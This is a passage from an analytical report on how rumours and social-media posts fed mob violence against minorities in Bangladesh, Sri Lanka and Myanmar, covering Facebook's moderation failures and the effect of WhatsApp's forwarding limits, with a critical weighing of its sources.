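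One user, a Bangladeshi living in Qatar, usually got between two and 250 responses to his posts about cricket, football and religion. At 5:56 pm that day he shared a video of a protest in Cumilla, and other people shared it more than 105,000 times. The story changed as it spread. In some versions, the Quran was at the feet of the goddess Durga, and in others the worshippers carried on with their ceremony after somebody asked them to stop.

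The violence continued across the country until October 19. Roy and colleagues report that at least ten people died, seven of them Hindus, and that more than 120 temples and temporary shrines were damaged. The Lowy Institute cites a local newspaper's count of seven deaths and attacks on more than 100 temples, festival sites, shops and homes. Police later arrested a man who they said had confessed to placing the Quran deliberately. Weeks after the arrests, popular Islamist profiles still carried the misleading videos.

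Bangladesh's main news outlets published almost nothing until that night. A journalism lecturer in Cumilla told BOOM that he had checked their websites all morning and had no idea what was happening in his own city. Editors had traditionally kept quiet about communal violence to avoid spreading it. An editor at BOOM's Bangladeshi branch argued that this made sense when people had no other source of news, but that on social media the silence left false claims unanswered. The head of multimedia at a news site replied that journalists had needed those hours to check the competing claims.

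A little evidence suggests that a quick correction can help. At 6 pm on October 13, a man with a Muslim name who lived next to the shrine wrote on Facebook that somebody had obviously staged the scene to start a riot. People shared his post more than 25,000 times. A local Hindu man credited the post with calming the city that evening, though the crowds might have gone home anyway. Attacks elsewhere continued for days.

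Some who spread the accusations seem to have believed them. Police arrested a young man from Jessore who had shared dozens of stories, mostly false, about Hindus insulting Islam. He told BOOM that he had believed them all because thousands of others had shared them. He also said that religious posts brought him friends and followers, so he was partly after attention.

False stories about Muslim attackers spread too. In October 2021 a Hindu student in Dhaka posted that Islamists had raped two Hindu women, which fact-checkers found to be untrue. He deleted the post for fear of arrest but still believed the story. Such stories have continued. *Was a Hindu Boy Lynched by Muslims Over Blasphemy in Bangladesh?* (Anika K, 2026) traced a video said to show a lynching in Patiya to 2024 footage of people vandalising an army vehicle.

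### Why checking the picture would not have been enough

None of these cases required generative AI. If The Daily Star's version is right, an expert could have detected the altered page at Ramu by examining the images. The picture at Nasirnagar was obviously a composite, but this was no defence for Das, because people were angry that he had supposedly posted it. The post at Borhanuddin came from Baidya's own account. The Cumilla video contained nothing fake to detect, because the Quran really was on the statue's lap. To clear the accused, somebody had to find out who had used an account or entered a shrine, which takes longer than checking an image for edits.

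A crowd may attack without seeing the alleged evidence itself. Before an attack in Homna in 2014, Islamic schools handed out leaflets accusing two young Hindus of insulting the Prophet Muhammad on Facebook, according to Roy and colleagues. Hundreds of people then attacked temples and at least 28 Hindu households. The leaflets only described the evidence, but they came from schools that people trusted.

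The violence at Ramu came eleven days after the first post, and at Cumilla it came within hours. On the last evening at Ramu, local politicians led processions while vehicles brought in outsiders. This timing suggests that a quick public correction would have been most useful at Cumilla. At Ramu, police could probably have done more by taking the processions seriously, even if nobody knew where the picture came from.

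### Extremism, weak law and impunity

Roy and colleagues blame the violence more on extremism, weak legal protection and impunity than on the posts themselves. They examine five cases from 2012 to 2021, in Ramu, Pabna, Homna, Rangpur and Cumilla, although they give the study period as 2011 to 2022. Nasirnagar and Borhanuddin are not among the five.

Frontiers in Sociology labels the article a "Perspective", which is closer to an argued opinion than to a full research study. The researchers took their facts from news reports and chose the cases to suit their aim, a choice they describe as biased. They call the work a detailed content analysis but do not explain how they coded the reports or measured the three causes. This design can show that the same conditions were present in five serious attacks and suggest explanations for others to test, but it cannot show that extremism mattered more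 than impunity, or that either mattered more than the posts. Five chosen cases also cannot support the article's other conclusion, that misinformation on social media is causing more and more attacks on minorities.

Some of the figures the article quotes support giving less weight to Facebook. Odhikar counted 134 attacks on minorities in 2007 and 573 in 2009, so most of that increase came well before Ramu, which the article treats as the first major case. Another rights group, Ain o Salish Kendra, counted about 3,600 attacks on Hindus from 2013 onwards, and only a small number of these can have followed a famous post.

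Extremism is a more doubtful explanation for the violence than the article's summary suggests. Roy and colleagues also cite commentators who think the organisers want land, money or political advantage and care little about religion. Roy and colleagues say that activists of the ruling party planned and carried out the attack at Nasirnagar. Both explanations could be true of different people in the same crowd, because a politician who wants his neighbours' land still needs followers who are angry about an insult to the Quran.

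Impunity is the explanation for the attacks with the best independent support. After Ramu, complainants filed 19 cases, and police charged close to 900 people. The Daily Star reported that trials could not begin because witnesses allegedly stayed away. Thirteen years later, most of the investigations were still unfinished, and a judicial inquiry's report was locked in a trunk because lawyers feared that opening it would put people in danger. Impunity helps explain why attacks keep happening, but it is less useful for explaining why Ramu burned on September 29 and not on September 19, since nobody expected punishment on either date. The screenshots and the processions explain the timing better.

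The police acted much faster against the accused than against the attackers. They arrested Das and Baidya and charged Uttam Barua, who had disappeared. An arrest can save a person from a mob, but it can also look like official confirmation of the accusation.

### Accusations since August 2024

A mass uprising brought down Bangladesh's government in August 2024. Mobs burned police stations and killed officers, and many police abandoned their posts, according to *Public order, crime and mob violence* (2025), a report by the European Union's asylum agency. The journalist Sanjoy Kumar Barua reports that mob violence of all kinds killed at least 153 people between August 2024 and September 2025. He also counted at least six mob attacks on Hindus over blasphemy allegations under the interim government that took over. In some of the later cases, it is unclear whether there was an online post at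 all.

The evidence for a mob attack is strongest in Gangachara, a subdistrict of Rangpur in northern Bangladesh. In July 2025, police there received a complaint that a 17-year-old Hindu student had insulted the Prophet Muhammad on Facebook, and they said they had confirmed it before they arrested him. Their account, reported in Editorji's *Mob Attacks Hindu Community Homes in Bangladesh Over Social Media Post*, leaves open whether he wrote the post himself. Corraya's *Hindu village in Rangpur vandalised over blasphemy accusation* reports that after the arrest, a mob vandalised a house it wrongly believed to be his. About 50 families later fled. Prothom Alo's *Rangpur teen arrested for 'hurting religious sentiments', 14 homes vandalised* describes police standing at a school while a mob wrecked homes 500 yards away. Officers had tried to resist, and several had been injured. The mob left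 when the army arrived.

In other cases the link between the accused and the post is weaker:

- In October 2024 students in Faridpur beat a Hindu classmate, Hridoy Pal, over a post from his account, which somebody had allegedly hacked. Army personnel then beat him too, according to Sanjoy Kumar Barua.
- Later that year, in the Dowarabazar area of Sunamganj, a local man wrote on Facebook that 21-year-old Akash Das had put an offensive picture in a comment. Northeast Herald's *Hindu businesses, houses attacked by mob in Sunamganj over alleged Facebook post* reports that the unrest began with the local man's post. People could therefore have reacted to the accusation without seeing the comment.
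- In June 2026 police in Tahirpur, also in Sunamganj, detained a young Hindu, Dipto Ray, over an alleged post. Protests and vandalism followed, according to India Blooms' *Tensions rise in Bangladesh's Sunamganj after Hindu youth detained over Facebook post* (2026). A minority rights group that examined the police complaint found no forensic proof that he had written or controlled the post.

The Human Rights Congress for Bangladesh Minorities documented 17 blasphemy cases between January and June 2026, according to Prokerala's *Rights body says blasphemy charges being misused against minorities in Bangladesh* (2026). The group campaigns on behalf of the people accused, so its count is best read as a list of the allegations it heard about.

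Muslims can also be victims. In April 2026 a mob in the western district of Kushtia hacked a Muslim spiritual leader to death for allegedly insulting Islam, according to OrissaPOST's *Mob attacks Hindu households, businesses in Bangladesh* (2026). The attackers also badly damaged a shrine. It is unclear whether a post played any part.

### The killing of Dipu Chandra Das

Dipu Chandra Das, a 27-year-old Hindu, worked as a quality checker at a garment factory in Bhaluka, north of Dhaka. On December 18, 2025, a crowd beat him to death over an alleged insult to the Prophet Muhammad, then hung his body from a tree beside a highway and burned it. Mobs set fire to the offices of two newspapers the same night.

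Investigators found no post, and a commander of the Rapid Action Battalion, an elite police unit, said that anything Das had put online would have left a trace. He added that nobody at the scene could confirm hearing an offensive remark, according to Dhaka Tribune's *What led to lynching, burning of Dipu Chandra Das* (2025). But Prothom Alo's *Garment worker beaten to death in Mymensingh* reports that factory workers claimed Das had insulted the Prophet while talking with colleagues at work. Their claim warrants caution because they spoke with the management's approval after police had arrested two of the factory's supervisors. One of those supervisors had heard that Das made the remark at a tea stall outside. Das's family and a local councillor suspected a dispute at work. His brother said that Das had recently taken a promotion exam and was in conflict with several colleagues over his position.

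The trouble began at about 4 pm, according to the Rapid Action Battalion. Managers had Das sign a resignation letter, which the factory's human resources manager said was fake and meant to calm the other workers. The industrial police say they heard nothing until about 7:50 pm, when 8,000 to 10,000 people were already on the road outside and traffic was blocking the way. The crowd took Das at about 8:30 pm. Prothom Alo's *Dipu Das forced to resign and handed over to enraged mob* reports the battalion's view that the floor supervisor handed him over. The management says the crowd broke through a small gate, and security camera footage supports this. The footage does not show why nobody called the police for hours, and the head of the local station said an earlier call could have saved Das's life.

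Nobody has established how the accusation got out of the factory. The human resources manager assumed workers had passed it on by phone. According to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, police eventually arrested 25 people, 12 of whom gave confessional statements in court. Police said two of those arrested had played a key part in provoking the crowd. Thousands of people had gathered over the alleged remarks, but no investigator could confirm them, and no picture, recording or screenshot supported the accusation.

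## Long-running hostile claims in Sri Lanka and Myanmar

In February 2018, a customer at a small restaurant in eastern Sri Lanka found a lump of dough in the food and mistook it for a pill that causes sterility. Sri Lankans had been hearing for years that Muslims were secretly sterilizing the Sinhalese, the mostly Buddhist majority. The dough was much weaker evidence than the pictures that preceded attacks in Bangladesh, but someone who already believed the claim could see it as proof.

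Sinhalese people make up about 75 per cent of Sri Lanka's population and Muslims about 9 per cent. People who repeated the sterilization story nevertheless saw Muslims as a threat to the survival of the Sinhalese, and Buddhist nationalists in Myanmar made a similar claim about Muslims there. In both countries, people interpreted new events, real and invented, as part of a plot they had already heard about.

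### The sterilization claim

The sterilization claim dates from at least 2012, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018* (2018), and the supposed method kept changing. According to Global Voices (2017), Bodu Bala Sena, a hardline Buddhist group, spread messages, mainly on Facebook, that accused a popular Muslim-owned shop of giving out toffees that caused sterility. Others blamed packets of gel in new clothes. Sunday Observer's *Tension in Ampara after fake ‘sterilization pills’ controversy* (2018) points out that the clothing shops in these stories almost always belonged to Muslims, and that mobs had attacked such shops in earlier years.

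Ordinary people would find secret sterilization hard to rule out, because the harm would take years to appear and any couple's trouble conceiving could seem to confirm it. The story also made targets of shops, which are easy to find. The Human Rights Commission of Sri Lanka's *Report of the Inquiry into Violent Events in Digana and Environs* (2025) suggests that the version about restaurants spread partly to scare customers away from Muslim businesses, which nationalist groups were already urging people to boycott. Some of those who spread it may therefore have cared more about trade than violence.

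Not long before the attack in Ampara, a false report on Facebook claimed that police had seized 23,000 sterilization pills from a Muslim pharmacist. Unlike the story about toffees, it had a precise number and the apparent authority of the police. According to Freedom House, the pharmacist was supposedly in a small village, but *Facebook Accused of Ignoring Government Warnings Before Mob Violence in Sri Lanka* (Morris, 2018), drawing on a New York Times investigation, places him in Ampara itself.

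### The confession in Ampara

A.L. Farsith had opened his restaurant in Ampara, a mostly Sinhalese town, a few weeks earlier. On February 26, 2018, a customer who had found dough in a meal there made a phone call, and 40 men arrived. They accused Farsith of putting sterilization pills in the food, and somebody filmed him as he nodded and said yes. He later told a reporter that his Sinhala was not very good, that he had never heard the word for these pills, and that he said yes because he was afraid for his life.

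Freedom House describes this as a misunderstanding, in which a Tamil speaker said yes to a question he couldn't understand. Farsith himself says he also answered out of fear, so he might have said yes even if he had understood. Quartz, citing the New York Times, calls him a restaurant worker, but the interview with Farsith is better evidence and indicates that he was the owner.

The mob attacked the restaurant, and the violence continued into the next morning. It damaged a mosque and several vehicles and injured five people, none seriously. Because of the video, the authorities held Farsith in custody while police had the food examined.

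The 40 men came because of a phone call, before anyone had filmed a confession. The video may have drawn in others later that night. According to Facebook's *Sri Lanka Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2020), the company's response to an outside study, the first violence in Ampara was reportedly linked to the video. Its greater effect probably came over the following days, when people elsewhere in Sri Lanka shared it as an admission of guilt. This required no fabrication, because the video really did show a Muslim restaurant owner agreeing that he had drugged his customers. Viewers could not tell how frightened he was or how little he had understood.

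The supposed drug was flour. The Government Analyst, who runs the state laboratory, found only "starchy food matter" in the sample from one meal, according to the Sunday Times' *Manhunt intensifies for Ampara suspects after pill turns to flour*. UNFPA Sri Lanka (2018), the local office of the United Nations' population agency, said in a joint statement with the World Health Organization that no known medicine can make a person permanently sterile, which also rules out the claims about the 23,000 pills and the toffees. Contraceptive pills work only temporarily, and an obstetrician told the Sunday Observer that all permanent methods involve surgery.

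The two agencies issued their statement on March 7, nine days after the attack, and the laboratory's result became public at about the same time. By then, riots had begun in the central district of Kandy. The Sunday Observer reported on March 4 that many health professionals had been reluctant to discuss such a sensitive subject. The newspaper's *No such thing as ‘sterilization pills’* (2018) describes a briefing that leading physicians held to debunk the claim about the pill, but this took place only after the riots had ended. The Human Rights Commission of Sri Lanka found that the experts' corrections never got as much publicity as the original claim.

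### Kandy, March 2018

A real death triggered the riots in Kandy, which had a separate cause from those in Ampara. At about 1 am on February 22, a lorry hit the side mirror of a three-wheeled taxi and drove on. The taxi's passengers, four Muslim men, followed it to a filling station in the town of Theldeniya and beat the driver, a 41-year-old Sinhalese man named H.G. Kumarasinghe. He died in hospital on March 3. People often treat the Kandy riots as a continuation of those in Ampara, and Facebook's 2020 response names the trigger for Kandy as the cause of both.

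The four men told the commission's staff that they had been drunk, that the lorry driver had refused to let them overtake, and that they had not known the driver's ethnicity. They had an obvious motive to say this, but the commission also treats the assault as an ordinary traffic dispute. Police arrested all four before any rioting began.

False claims about Kumarasinghe's death soon appeared. One was that the police had released the suspects on bail. Another came from people on Facebook, who reused a photograph of his body taken during the post-mortem examination and said that the surgical cuts were wounds inflicted by his attackers.

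A third claim, that the driver's attackers belonged to a Muslim plot to wipe out Sri Lanka's Buddhists, connected his death to the older story. Taub and Fisher visited his relatives for *Where Countries Are Tinderboxes and Facebook Is a Match* (2018). The relatives had read the claim on Facebook, believed it completely and shared similar posts, and a cousin spoke of a growing desire for revenge. None of them joined the riots, though they had a stronger motive than almost anyone else in the district.

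Other people organized the violence. On March 4, a crowd burned two shops at a road junction near the driver's village, and police arrested 24 people. The next day, several monks went to the police station to demand the release of those arrested. Amith Weerasinghe, a 27-year-old mason who led a Sinhala nationalist group called Mahason Balakaya, was with them. He also posted a video to his more than 150,000 Facebook followers, saying that Muslims had completely taken over and urging Sinhalese people in the area to wake up, according to Sri Lanka Brief. He later denied organizing the violence and said the police had framed him.

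By about 2 pm, a crowd had reached Digana, a town with many Muslim-owned shops. The police had expected trouble at the funeral in the driver's village and had sent most of their officers there and to Theldeniya. In Digana, about 35 police officers and 12 members of the Special Task Force, a police commando unit, faced 2,000 to 3,000 people. Elsewhere on the road, attackers felled trees to delay reinforcements. They also stopped a fire engine and emptied its water onto the ground. Abdul Basith, 24, died of smoke inhalation in his family's home above his father's shop.

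Police recorded 270 incidents on March 5 but only 42 the following day, when the violence had almost stopped. Then somebody broke three small windows at a Buddhist temple in Poojapitiya. This grew into a rumor that a mob had killed the chief monk, who was ill in bed but alive. A hand grenade then went off in a crowd that was attacking Muslim shops nearby and killed a Sinhalese man. He or someone close to him was probably carrying it. His death led to more rumors of murdered monks, and police recorded 254 incidents that day. In another town, people mistook four burned shop mannequins for dead bodies.

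These rumors fit Knopf's argument that conflict creates much of the ambiguity. In a quieter week, three broken windows would have been minor vandalism.

The commission concluded that certain groups had planned the riots, and the evidence for this is fairly good. White flags, a sign of mourning, lined the main road for miles but did not appear in the dead man's village. Attackers brought petrol bombs and knew which buildings to hit. Muslims owned 533 of the 578 damaged properties. Many survivors blamed outsiders, but most of the people arrested from outside the immediate area lived within five to ten kilometres.

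It is harder to say how much the sterilization claim contributed to the Kandy riots. The video from Ampara went viral just before them, and the senior civil servant in Poojapitiya suggested that the rumor was one cause. But several of the men in detention said that Muslims were taking over trade, as Weerasinghe had claimed about Digana in another video, and the damage fits that complaint better. Both stories portrayed Muslims as displacing the Sinhalese, so someone who believed one could easily have believed the other.

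### Conflicting dates and death counts

Malinga (2025), in *HRCSL report reveals police weaknesses, delays and intelligence gaps*, dates the fatal dispute to March 2, eight days after the assault and one day before the driver died. Human Rights Watch (2018) says the riots began on March 3, although only a peaceful protest took place that night. It also dates the state of emergency to March 6, while the commission gives midnight on March 7. The commission's dates are the most reliable because it had police records and took testimony under oath.

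The casualty figures vary more. Two later sources are Amnesty International's *From Burning Houses to Burning Bodies* (2021) and The Jakarta Post's *Facebook apologizes for role in 2018 Sri Lanka unrest* (2020).

| Source | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | 1 | – |
| Human Rights Watch, during the riots | At least 2 | – |
| Facebook | 2 | 10 |
| The Jakarta Post | At least 3 | 20 |
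| Human Rights Commission of Sri Lanka | 3, including the driver | 27 |

The totals probably differ because the sources count different deaths. Rioters killed only Basith that week. Adding the man who died in the grenade explosion makes two, and adding Kumarasinghe makes three. The commission's total leaves out a Muslim cleric whom masked men beat with an iron rod on a bus on March 7. He reportedly died of his injuries that December.

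### Facebook's response in Sri Lanka

Facebook had received many warnings. In October 2017, according to Morris, Sri Lankan officials asked the company to enforce its hate speech rules better, hire more Sinhala speakers and give the officials someone to contact. Facebook told them to rely on its reporting tool. The Centre for Policy Alternatives, a Sri Lankan research group, used it to report posts, including one that called for killing all Muslims, even infants. Facebook decided that nearly everything the group reported was within its rules.

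Sri Lankan officials said in 2018 that Facebook had only two people reviewing content in Sinhala, The Jakarta Post reports, and about 25 jobs for Sinhala speakers had been open since the previous June. Worldwide, Facebook supported more than 100 languages but had about 14,000 people checking posts in just over 40 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). AI developers now face a similar gap in less-used languages.

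Additional moderators would have caught the open calls for killing, but they might have had more trouble with the group Mahason Balakaya, whose page stayed up until after the riots. Police who had sent undercover officers to the group's meetings said it never directly called for violence at them, and that even its posts during the riots were veiled. To understand those posts, a moderator would have needed to know the local situation as well as the language.

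Facebook hired Article One, a human rights consultancy, to examine its part in the violence. *Assessing the Human Rights Impact of the Facebook Platform in Sri Lanka* (2018) draws on interviews with 29 civil society organisations and other experts, and on focus groups with 150 users. The consultants found that Facebook had contributed to the spread of rumors and hate speech, which "may have led to" violence offline. They criticised the company for its limited knowledge of local languages and culture and for leaving up posts that broke its rules. They added that algorithms designed to increase engagement, which Facebook had since dropped, might have made matters worse. Most of the organisations said they had been trying to alert the company to misuse since as early as 2009, and many felt it hardly responded until the government blocked Facebook.

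The caution of "may have" is appropriate because interviews can establish that people warned Facebook and that harmful posts stayed up, but not how many rioters acted on a post. The consultants were also working for the company they were assessing. But most of their interviewees defended Facebook as valuable to the country if properly managed, so they were probably not exaggerating its failures out of hostility.

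Between March and September 2018, the company brought in 57 moderators for Sri Lanka and improved its automatic detection of hate speech in Sinhala. It also began removing unverifiable rumors that might contribute to imminent physical harm, so moderators no longer had to prove a claim false. When it released the findings in May 2020, it told Bloomberg News that it recognized and apologized for "the very real human rights impacts that resulted".

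The government's block on Facebook, WhatsApp and two other services lasted from March 7 to 15, 2018. Survivors and police officers welcomed it. The rioting stopped almost at once, but the army had moved in at the same time, and some people got around the block. It is therefore hard to tell how much the block achieved by itself.

In a chapter added in 2025, the commission's current members warn against treating social media as the root cause. Violence against Sri Lankan Muslims long predates social media, with one of the worst episodes in 1915 and others in 1976 and 1982. The members also blame impunity. By March 2025, seven years after the riots, no court had convicted anyone of inciting them. Wijesinghe (2025), in *HRCSL report on Digana riots*, objects that the commission failed to recommend action against the perpetrators, including members of the Special Task Force whom Muslim residents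 had accused of beating them.

### Mandalay, July 2014

Some Buddhist groups in Myanmar accused Muslims of conspiring to dominate the country, according to Global Voices (2014). A nationalist movement called 969 urged people to buy only from Buddhists. Mercy Corps (2014), an aid organisation, links the campaign to real economic grievances and says people took the law into their own hands partly because they couldn't rely on the police or the courts.

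Justice Trust, an American rights group, identified a pattern in the attacks that followed. Somebody first accused a Muslim man of a crime, usually against a Buddhist woman, and nationalist groups then used social media to stir up anger about it, according to Coconuts' *The 5 most explosive allegations from the new report on communal violence*. Because the hostile story was about Muslim men in general, each new accusation needed only a name and a place.

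On July 1, 2014, the nationalist monk Ashin Wirathu spread an accusation on Facebook that the Muslim owners of a teashop in Mandalay, Myanmar's second-largest city, had raped a Buddhist employee. A crowd gathered that evening. By the next day, two men were dead and about a dozen people wounded, according to *Anti-muslim riots turn deadly in Myanmar's Mandalay city* (2014). Later that month, the government announced that the woman had admitted inventing the rape for money.

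Witnesses described the Mandalay rioters as more organized than a crowd of angry neighbours. A Muslim association quoted in The Diplomat's *The Meaning of the Mandalay Riots in Myanmar* (2014) said that a van and about 30 motorbikes had carried men with machetes around the city to look for Muslims and Muslim-owned shops. A newspaper editor saw about 25 people on motorbikes throwing stones and singing the national anthem. He said that about 200 riot police stood within ten metres and did nothing, according to MINA News' *Rights Group*. Hours before the riot, a Buddhist youth association had warned that people planned to use social networks to provoke religious violence.

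Justice Trust concluded that organized gangs had carried out the attack and made it look spontaneous. It believed that government hardliners were behind such violence and wanted to derail the country's move to democracy (Lipes, 2015, *Myanmar hard-liners sowing unrest to undermine democratic reform*). Human Rights Watch (2014) was less certain, and asked whether the riot was spontaneous or part of a political scheme before the 2015 elections. It noted that Wirathu opposed a constitutional change that would have let Aung San Suu Kyi become president.

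The evidence that armed gangs took part and police stood idle is stronger than the evidence about who, if anyone, sent the gangs. If somebody did send them, the gangs may not have cared whether the rape had happened. The rumor would still have been useful, because it would have made a planned attack look like public anger and given bystanders a reason not to help the victims. Mandalay may not be typical. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Interpreting Communal Violence in Myanmar* describes violence between 2012 and 2014 that ranged from brief local clashes to large attacks with apparent state support.

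### The chain messages of September 2017

In early September 2017, two sets of chain messages spread through Facebook Messenger in Myanmar. One warned Buddhists that Muslims would attack on September 11, and the other warned Muslims that Buddhist nationalists would attack them the same day. Six Myanmar civil society groups wrote in an April 2018 open letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the messages had reached the whole country and caused at least three violent incidents, though no bloodshed.

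Such warnings can seem to confirm each other. If Muslims gather at a mosque to protect it, Buddhists who have been warned of a Muslim attack may think it is about to begin. In a similar case in Digana on March 4, 2018, a local official telephoned the Special Task Force to say that Muslims at a mosque were preparing to attack Sinhalese people. Officers went there, and worshippers later complained that the officers had beaten them as they left prayers. Police also found petrol bombs outside a Muslim man's house, but could not tell whether he meant to attack anyone or defend himself.

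Zuckerberg had said in an interview that Facebook's systems detected the messages. The six groups replied that they had found the messages themselves and had emailed the company after the warnings had been circulating for three days. Users in Myanmar had no way to report the messages in Messenger.

### Facebook and the army's campaign against the Rohingya

The chain messages appeared less than two weeks after Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people in the western state of Rakhine. The timing probably made both warnings easier to believe. But the campaign was a military operation, not a mob's reaction to a rumor, and correcting a rumor would not have stopped it. Soldiers killed thousands of people and burned hundreds of villages. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018)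 documents consistent patterns of serious human rights violations, and ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation, notes that the mission held the army primarily responsible.

The distinction affects how much the studies of Facebook in Myanmar can explain about mobs. Amnesty International's 2022 report *The Social Atrocity* argues that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that the company contributed substantially to the harm they suffered. That argument is mainly about the years of propaganda around the army's campaign, and does not establish what brought a crowd to a teashop in Mandalay. Facebook commissioned an assessment from BSR, a consultancy, that covered the country more broadly. When Facebook published it in November 2018, it accepted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its service to incite violence.

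Moderation failed in both kinds of violence. According to Amnesty's 2022 report, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin, when the Mandalay riot took place in mid-2014. The UN mission called the company's response "slow and ineffective" but did not try to determine how much of the violence the posts had caused. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) calls for an independent and thorough examination of that question.

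## How the messages spread and what forwarding limits did

Unlike Facebook, which could read the posts its moderators missed, WhatsApp cannot read its users' messages. So when rumors about kidnappers were leading to killings in India in 2018, WhatsApp made all messages harder to forward, whether true or false. Whether this could work depends on how warnings spread between private groups and why people act on them.

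### Trust and repetition

Banaji and colleagues found that people judge a forwarded warning largely by who sent it. They also found, as quoted in HuffPost India, that "civic trust" in India follows family, community and political ties more closely than earlier research had reported. A cousin who forwards a video may well be honest, but her honesty is little evidence that the video is accurate, because she only passed it on.

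The same warning can also reach one person several times. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, mapped 5,839 public political groups in India and linked any two that shared a member. On average, two groups linked to the same third group were also linked to each other about 59 per cent of the time. Some users belonged to more than 300 groups. Village groups probably often overlap too, because the same people are relatives, neighbours and members of the same caste. Someone who gets the warning from an uncle, an old classmate and the village group may think three sources have confirmed it, even though all three passed on the same clip.

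Group members rarely challenge false messages. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, examined 158 false or misleading messages in the groups of one Indian village and found at most one that another member had corrected. Fact-checkers had already debunked 60 of the 158, but their work rarely reaches such groups, partly because their tiplines depend on users sending in messages. When nobody objects to a message, a recipient could easily assume that their neighbours agree with it.

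The warning becomes even more credible when people see their neighbours acting on it. A 22-year-old in the Barabanki district of Uttar Pradesh told Gaon Connection that people in his village stayed awake at night and didn't let children go out alone (*Child-lifters don’t exist, say the police. So, why these mob lynchings?*).

### What circulates in private groups

Most early research on WhatsApp used public groups, which anyone with a link can join. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) presents a tool for studying private groups, which lets people donate messages from groups they choose. Researchers have used it in two rural parts of India.

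The smaller study, by Garimella and colleagues, took place in a village in the eastern state of Jharkhand, in an area with frequent mob violence. In mid-2023, 31 men donated data from 164 WhatsApp groups. About 22 per cent of these were groups for the village or the wider region, and only 7 per cent were family groups. Caste groups and Hindu nationalist religious groups made up 13 per cent of the groups but accounted for 40 per cent of the viral messages, which WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times". The familiar account of rumors spreading through family groups may therefore be incomplete. However, the tool used to collect the data left out groups with fewer than six members and one-to-one chats, where relatives may share a lot.

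Of the 604 viral messages, 26 per cent contained misinformation, 21 per cent were religious propaganda aimed at Hindus and 20 per cent were hate speech. Only 6 per cent were entertainment. A message could be in more than one category. Anti-Muslim content made up 44 per cent of the misinformation. Members of these groups were thus regularly receiving hostile messages about Muslims, whether or not anyone nearby had been accused of wrongdoing. All the donors were Hindu men, so the study cannot show what the village's many Muslims were receiving.

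*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) uses a much larger dataset, donated by 3,500 people in randomly chosen villages in Uttar Pradesh, with quotas for age, caste and religion. The dataset contains more than five million messages from 5,953 groups, half of which had at least 104 members. At least 70 per cent of the messages had never been forwarded, and only about 1.5 per cent had been forwarded five times or more. A fact-checker examined 2,019 viral items from late 2023 and classed 401 as misinformation. Most of the others were harmless, such as greetings, advertisements, news and religious content.

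Liu and colleagues estimate that harmful messages reached nearly twice as many people as ordinary viral messages. They reached about five times as many as ordinary messages in general, but that comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers picked the harmful messages from those that had already gone viral. Both estimates depend on a model, since the researchers saw perhaps 2 per cent of the groups and had to infer the routes between them from when each message appeared.

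Neither study measured how much false content people see overall. The best estimate for pictures comes from *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (Garimella and Eckles, 2020). The researchers collected 1.6 million images from public groups around the 2019 Indian election and had three journalists classify a sample of 2,500. They estimated that about 13 per cent of the images people shared were misinformation. The journalists couldn't classify about 42 per cent, so the true share may be higher.

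| Study | Groups | What the researchers checked | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garimella and Eckles | Public political groups across India, 2018–19 | A sample of all images | About 13% |
| Liu and colleagues | Groups in villages in Uttar Pradesh, 2023–24 | 2,019 viral items | 20% |
| Garimella and colleagues | Private groups in one Jharkhand village, 2023 | 604 viral messages | 26% |

Old images taken out of context made up 34 per cent of the false pictures that Garimella and Eckles found. Memes with invented quotes or statistics made up 30 per cent, and edited photographs 10 per cent. These pictures circulated before AI image generators were widely available.

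### From 256 chats to one

WhatsApp originally let users forward a message to up to 256 chats at once. On July 19, 2018, less than three weeks after the killings at Rainpada, WhatsApp announced a lower limit in *More changes to forwarding* (2018). The new limit was 20 chats in most of the world, according to Fortune (2018), but five in India, where people forwarded more than in any other country. WhatsApp also removed the quick forward button beside photos and videos in India. In January 2019, it extended the five-chat limit to everyone.

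Later that year, the company began marking messages that users had forwarded many times with a double arrow. In April 2020, Meta's *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private* (2020) announced that people could forward these messages to only one chat at a time. WABetaInfo, a site that follows test versions of WhatsApp, later reported that users could no longer send any already forwarded message to more than one group at a time.

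Meta says the earlier limits reduced forwarding worldwide by 25 per cent. After the 2020 change, the company reported a 70 per cent drop in highly forwarded messages within about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). Nobody outside the company can check either figure. The first includes every forward, even prayers and jokes, so it doesn't show how much less often people forwarded false warnings. The second is more relevant, but it compares a fortnight with a period in which the company had seen unusually heavy forwarding, so some of the drop might have happened anyway.

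### Slowing a message or stopping it

A simple calculation, similar to one that epidemiologists use for diseases, shows what a limit can achieve:

new readers per reader = share of readers who forward × chats each of them forwards to × new readers in each chat

If the result is above 1, each round of forwarding reaches more new people than the last, and if it is below 1, the message dies out. As an invented example, suppose that 2 per cent of readers forward a warning, always to as many chats as the limit allows, and that each chat contains 30 people who haven't seen it.

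| Limit | Calculation | New readers per reader |
|---|---|---|
| 20 chats | 0.02 × 20 × 30 | 12 |
| 5 chats | 0.02 × 5 × 30 | 3 |
| 1 chat | 0.02 × 1 × 30 | 0.6 |

Cutting the limit from 20 chats to five removes three-quarters of the new readers in each round, but each round still reaches more new readers than the last. The number of new readers per round grows 20,000-fold in about nine rounds instead of four. With a limit of one chat, 1,000 readers lead to 600 more, then 360, and the message reaches about 2,500 people before it stops spreading.

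This result depends on the share of readers who forward the message and the number of new readers in each chat. If 2 per cent of readers forward it, even the one-chat limit fails once each chat has more than 50 new readers. Half of the groups in the Jharkhand study had 33 members or fewer, but half of those in Uttar Pradesh had 104 or more. With 30 new readers in each chat, the limit fails if more than about 3 per cent of readers forward the message. A frightening warning about children could easily exceed that rate, so the most dangerous rumors may be the hardest to stop this way. A limit of five also makes no difference to the many people who forward a message to only one or two chats anyway.

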